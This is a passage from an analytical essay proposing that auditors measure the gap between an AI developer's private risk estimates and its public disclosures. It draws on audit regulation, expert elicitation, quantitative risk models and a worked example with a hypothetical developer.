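Auditors often fall short of these standards. IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026), from an association of 56 audit regulators, covers the six largest audit networks. Regulators found at least one significant deficiency in 35% of the listed-company audits they inspected, up from 26% in 2022 but below the 47% in 2014. Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey* gives the count as 292 of 836 audits and lists accounting estimates among the areas with the highest rates. A deficiency means the auditor did too little work to meet the standard, not necessarily that the accounts were wrong.

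There is little evidence on whether better rules produce better estimates. The PCAOB tightened its requirements for auditing estimates and using specialists from December 2020, and reviewed the results in *Evidence on the Initial Impact of New Requirements for Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2022). About a third of the 17 audit firms it surveyed said their work had improved. Most of the 31 audit partners it interviewed thought the rules had added less than 1% to the hours spent on an audit. The PCAOB could not run a large statistical test of the rules on estimates because it lacked systematic data on qualities such as an auditor's skepticism.

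Griffith (2014), in *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates*, found that auditors who considered a client credible paid less attention to specialists' caveats and judged a biased estimate more reasonable. A developer with a reputation for candor might get an easier audit than it should. Stuber notes that significant errors in audited fair values have persisted despite extensive criticism from the PCAOB.

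Some estimates may be too uncertain to audit well. Christensen, Glover and Wood (2012), in *Extreme Estimation Uncertainty in Fair Value Estimates*, reported that the uncertainty in some companies' figures was many times larger than the amount auditors would treat as material, and asked whether regulators were demanding more assurance than auditors could give. *Division of Labor Between Auditors and Valuation Specialists* predicts little change from the PCAOB's amended standards, partly because no standard can reduce the uncertainty in the values.

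It would therefore be unwise to ask an auditor whether a developer's estimate of a 0.1% chance of disaster is correct. Measuring the gap is easier because the auditor compares the company's private and public estimates of the same risk. The auditor can see that a private 5% and a public 0.5% conflict without knowing the true probability.

### Steps for an AI developer

The comparison has six steps.

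1. Fix the scenarios. Each one states the event, the damage, the period, the models involved and the safeguards in place. Several developers should use the same list, and someone outside the companies should write it, since a developer could leave out the events it least wants to discuss.
2. Collect internal estimates under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor first asks for existing records, such as budget papers, board minutes and insurance applications, and notes who wrote each one and when. Staff then make new estimates for any scenario that the records don't cover. The auditor keeps old and new estimates apart, because staff who make a new one know that someone will compare it with the company's disclosures.
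3. Extract what each disclosure implies. Two readers who have not seen the internal estimates separately turn each passage into a range of probabilities and costs. If their ranges differ widely, the passage is vague.
4. Align the event, the period, the safeguards and the bearer of the loss. A reconciliation lists any differences in definition that remain.
5. Compute the gap for each scenario.
6. Report the result without revealing the figures.

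Publishing an exact ratio would reveal the internal estimate. If a developer publicly puts a risk at 0.5% and the auditor publishes a ratio of 4, anyone can work out that the private figure is 2%. The auditor could instead publish a band, such as "within a factor of 3", "between 3 and 10" or "above 10". A reader who saw the middle band would know only that the private figure was between 1.5% and 5%. The company's board could still see the full results. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full audit reports to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

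Developers could publish the bands in reports that investors already read. The nonprofit Partnership on AI argues in *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* that companies need better guidance on using existing disclosure standards, not a new standard for AI.

### Turning words into probabilities

Most disclosures use words instead of numbers, and people read the same word very differently. In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the report, later asked his colleagues, who had all approved that sentence, what odds they had had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

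Accountants have similar trouble with the grades for loss contingencies, such as "remote". In studies published in 1994 and 1995, Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson found that auditors attached different probabilities to these phrases, and that their interpretations also depended on the context. Someone auditing an AI developer therefore can't use a table to convert "remote" into a probability and treat the result as the company's estimate.

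Defining the words helps only partly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very unlikely" for a chance of 10% or less. David Budescu and colleagues tested the panel's vocabulary on readers in 24 countries and reported in 2014 that people's interpretations were closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the number appeared beside the word. A developer could easily put numbers beside "low" and "very low" too.

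Ordinary scales also stop too early for catastrophes. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from zero to 1%.

The auditor's result should reflect this ambiguity. Suppose readers take "remote" to mean anywhere from 1% to 10%, and the internal estimate is 5%. The internal figure is then between half and five times the disclosed one, so the auditor can't say whether the company understated the risk. "Could" fits almost any probability, so the auditor should count a passage that offers only "could" as containing no estimate.

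### Asking experts for numbers

When a developer has no written estimate, the auditor has to ask its staff, and the way the auditor asks affects the result. In the Delphi method, people answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. Answering separately at first prevents a senior manager from setting the figure for everyone. If staff choose from a list of probability ranges, the list also has to separate low probabilities. In Anthropic's survey of its researchers, the lowest option covered every chance below 50%, which would be useless for estimating the risk of a disaster because a 1% chance and a 40% chance would get the same answer.

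MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a Delphi study of 272 experts. On average, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organizations took no further precautions. With practical, cost-effective precautions, they still gave all 24 a chance above 5%. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a harm such as the collapse of democratic norms.

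A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, or 21 times the hypothetical developer's 0.1% for a biological disaster. Both estimates could still be honest, because the experts were considering AI from every developer, and $100 billion of damage is one-fiftieth of the $5 trillion in the developer's scenario.

The experts' numbers may also be too high. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks overlap, since one disaster could belong to several categories, so the true figure is lower. Still, the experts might not have accepted the combined chance their estimates imply if they had seen it. An average can also mislead by giving a figure that no expert chose. For example, if nine experts say 1% and one says 91%, the average is 10%.

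Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to test experts before relying on them. Each expert first answers questions whose answers the organizers know, giving a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges contain the truth about 18 times. An expert whose ranges contain it only nine times is overconfident and gets little weight in the final estimate.

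A developer could draw these questions from its own records, for example by asking staff how many times users got past a certain filter last quarter. The test would identify staff whose ranges are consistently too narrow, though it wouldn't show who is good at estimating disasters.

### Building an estimate from parts

A risk model divides an event into steps and estimates each one. Suppose criminals make 100 serious attempts a year to use a developer's model for a $2 billion cyberattack, and each attempt has a 0.05% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in a year is about 5%. If a new model doubled both the number of attempts and the success rate, the chance would rise to about 18%. Two employees who disagree about the total can find the step they disagree about, and the auditor can check whether the company disclosed a change in that step.

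SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). It estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and the damage they do. It linked these estimates to AI models' scores on hacking tests, so that a better score would produce a higher estimate of risk. The link depends on judgments, some from human experts and some from language models playing experts, which may share the same mistakes.

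For its 2025 study of biological risks, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but further testing suggested that a model released in April 2025 already had. With stronger safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the median estimate dropped to 0.4%.

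One assumption about what AI can do changed the estimate fivefold, and the experts were wrong about when it would come true. A developer's estimate of biological risk is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states which capabilities and safeguards the estimate assumes.

### Four measures of the gap

No single number describes every difference between an internal estimate and a disclosure, so the auditor needs several.

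| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Ratio of estimates | Internal estimate ÷ the estimate that the disclosure implies |
| Overlap of ranges | No gap if the two ranges overlap; otherwise, the ratio between their nearest ends |
| Share of scenarios omitted | Scenarios for which the company disclosed no usable estimate ÷ all scenarios |
| Disclosure lag | Days from a significant change in the internal estimate to a matching change in the disclosure |

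A ratio above 1 means the company disclosed less risk than it estimated. The ratio works when the internal estimate and the disclosure are both single figures, but experts usually give ranges. If the internal range is 2% to 8% and the disclosure implies 0.1% to 1%, the nearest ends are 2% and 1%, so the gap is a factor of two.

This follows the rule in the PCAOB's standard on misstatements. *The Effects of Uncertainty and Disclosure on Auditors' Fair Value Materiality Decisions* provides evidence that auditors measure from the nearest end of their range, not its middle. A company could exploit the rule by always disclosing the lowest figure that still touches the internal range. The auditor should therefore also count the scenarios in which the middle of the disclosed range is below the middle of the internal one. If honest errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, all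 eight scenarios would come out low once in 256 times. With only four scenarios, all would come out low once in 16 times, so that result would be weak evidence of bias.

The auditor measures the lag for estimates much as for incidents. If staff raised their estimate of a probability from 1% to 5% in March and the company updated its risk report in September, the lag is about six months. If the company has not updated the report by the time of the audit, the auditor records the days elapsed as a minimum.

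### The $500 billion developer

Suppose that staff at the invented developer have estimated four scenarios for the coming year, and that the company would pay for all the damage in the first two.

| Scenario | Yearly chance | Loss if it happens | Expected company loss | Expected third-party loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a model for a cyberattack | 5% | $2 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
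| An agent breaches another firm | 30% | $200 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| A model contributes to a biological disaster | 0.1% | $5 trillion | $500 million | $5 billion |
| The company halts a release | 20% | $5 billion | $1 billion | None |
| Total | | | $1.66 billion | $5.16 billion |

The company's loss from the biological disaster is again limited to its $500 billion value. Assuming that the company pays in full for the first two scenarios makes little difference, because its expected loss would still be $1.5 billion if it paid nothing for them.

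Suppose the developer tells investors that it expects safety incidents to cost it up to $500 million a year. The gap depends heavily on which internal figure the auditor compares with that statement.

| Internal figure | Amount | Ratio to $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party loss | $5.16 billion | 10.3 |
| Company loss, all four scenarios | $1.66 billion | 3.3 |
| Company loss, without the halted release | $0.66 billion | 1.3 |

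The right ratio is 1.3, because the statement concerned the company's own costs from safety incidents and a halted release is a business decision. A critic who used the ratio of 10.3 instead could wrongly accuse the company of hiding nine-tenths of the danger. The developer still omitted the halted release, which is one of four scenarios but accounts for 60% of the company's expected loss and none of the damage to third parties. Omitting the biological disaster instead would also leave out one scenario in four, but that scenario accounts for 30% of the company's expected loss and 97% of the damage to third parties. The auditor should therefore report omissions by cost as well as by number.

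Few people would be surprised if the 0.1% were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Yearly chance of a biological disaster | Company loss, all four scenarios | Company loss, without the halted release | Ratio to $500 million | Third-party loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1.21 billion | $0.21 billion | 0.4 | $0.66 billion |
| 0.1% | $1.66 billion | $0.66 billion | 1.3 | $5.16 billion |
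| 1% | $6.16 billion | $5.16 billion | 10.3 | $50.16 billion |

The loss the developer disclosed to investors was more than twice its staff's estimate at the lowest probability and a tenth of their estimate at the highest. Over that range, the third-party loss grows 76-fold, while the company's total loss grows only fivefold because the halted release contributes $1 billion whatever the chance of a disaster.

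If the staff disagree by this much, the auditor should report a range. Publishing the estimate for the biological scenario separately would also help, since it is the least certain number and would otherwise determine the result for all the others.

### Objections and replies

A total of $1.66 billion looks much more exact than the guesses behind it. Critics of quantification worry that investors will remember the number and forget the caveats. The bands and publishing the result under several probabilities both reduce this problem. *Commentary on auditing high-uncertainty fair value estimates* (2012) similarly proposes that financial accounts disclose how accurate management's past estimates were and how uncertain the current ones are. Replacing the number with "very low" would make the estimate harder to check without making it more accurate. Still, even a band may convey too much confidence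 about a disaster with no precedent. An auditor should be free to report that the evidence supports no comparison.

Lawyers may object that showing estimates to an auditor would make it easier for opponents in a lawsuit to obtain those estimates. US law generally protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice, but sharing them with an outsider usually ends that protection. Courts are more willing to keep protecting documents prepared for litigation after a company shares them. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that Dow Chemical had not lost protection for such documents by showing them to its auditor, Deloitte.

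A company can't make an ordinary business estimate privileged just by sending it through a lawyer. In 2020 a federal judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been different without the threat of lawsuits. Most of what an AI auditor needs was probably never privileged, but the company may still fear that an audit would make it easier for plaintiffs to find. Legislators could reduce that fear with a rule for AI auditors like the one that lets banks give privileged documents to their federal supervisors without losing protection against anyone else.

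Some of the evidence could also help criminals. A detailed biological scenario might describe a route to a weapon, and even a published band could show attackers which safeguard the company privately considers weak. But to compute the gap, an auditor mainly needs the probability, the loss and the general assumptions, not the technical details. For anything more sensitive, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read it at the company's offices under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The auditor could also combine the dangerous scenarios in the public version, or delay publication until the company has fixed the weakness. Readers would then learn less, but that seems acceptable in these cases.

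Independence may be harder to secure. If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and working for a developer. They also propose a body modeled on the PCAOB to audit the auditors.

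The PCAOB's recent record shows that such a body could come under pressure too. In August 2026 it reported serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits it had inspected at the Big Four, the largest audit firms, down from 20% a year earlier and 26% the year before that. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient, since the SEC had replaced nearly all of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. The post estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability of so large a drop occurring by chance, but inspectors do not choose audits at random, so a change in selection could also explain it.

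*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) gives much higher rates for the next two firms, 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton. Inspectors were therefore still reporting many serious deficiencies outside the Big Four, but that doesn't rule out the possibility, raised in the post, that regulators favored the most influential firms. The post describes this explanation as speculative because the inspection process is confidential. An AI regulator could avoid part of that problem by publishing how many findings it dropped between the draft and final versions of each report.

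The most serious objection is that developers will respond by writing down fewer estimates. The procedure partly addresses this by requiring staff to estimate the shared scenarios every year, whatever other records the company keeps. A refusal to do so should count as an omission, and the auditor should report it by name. This has a precedent in financial auditing, where the PCAOB's definition of an accounting estimate includes a decision not to recognize something in the accounts. Likewise, recording no estimate for a disaster would be a decision that the auditor could examine.

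A company could also close the gap by lowering its internal estimates instead of disclosing more. Managers might encourage staff to say 0.01% when they believe 0.1%. To make this harder, the auditor could collect anonymous estimates directly from staff and compare them with the company's official estimates and with any records from before the audits began. If the official estimate for a scenario fell from 0.1% to 0.01% in the first year of auditing while the models became more capable, the auditor would have good reason to ask what explained the drop.
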